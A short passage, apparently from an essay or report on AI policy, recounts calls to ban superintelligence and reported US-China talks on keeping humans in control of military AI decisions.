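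Prohibition would require much more from governments. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calls for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In September, the United States and China agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from their talks included this.
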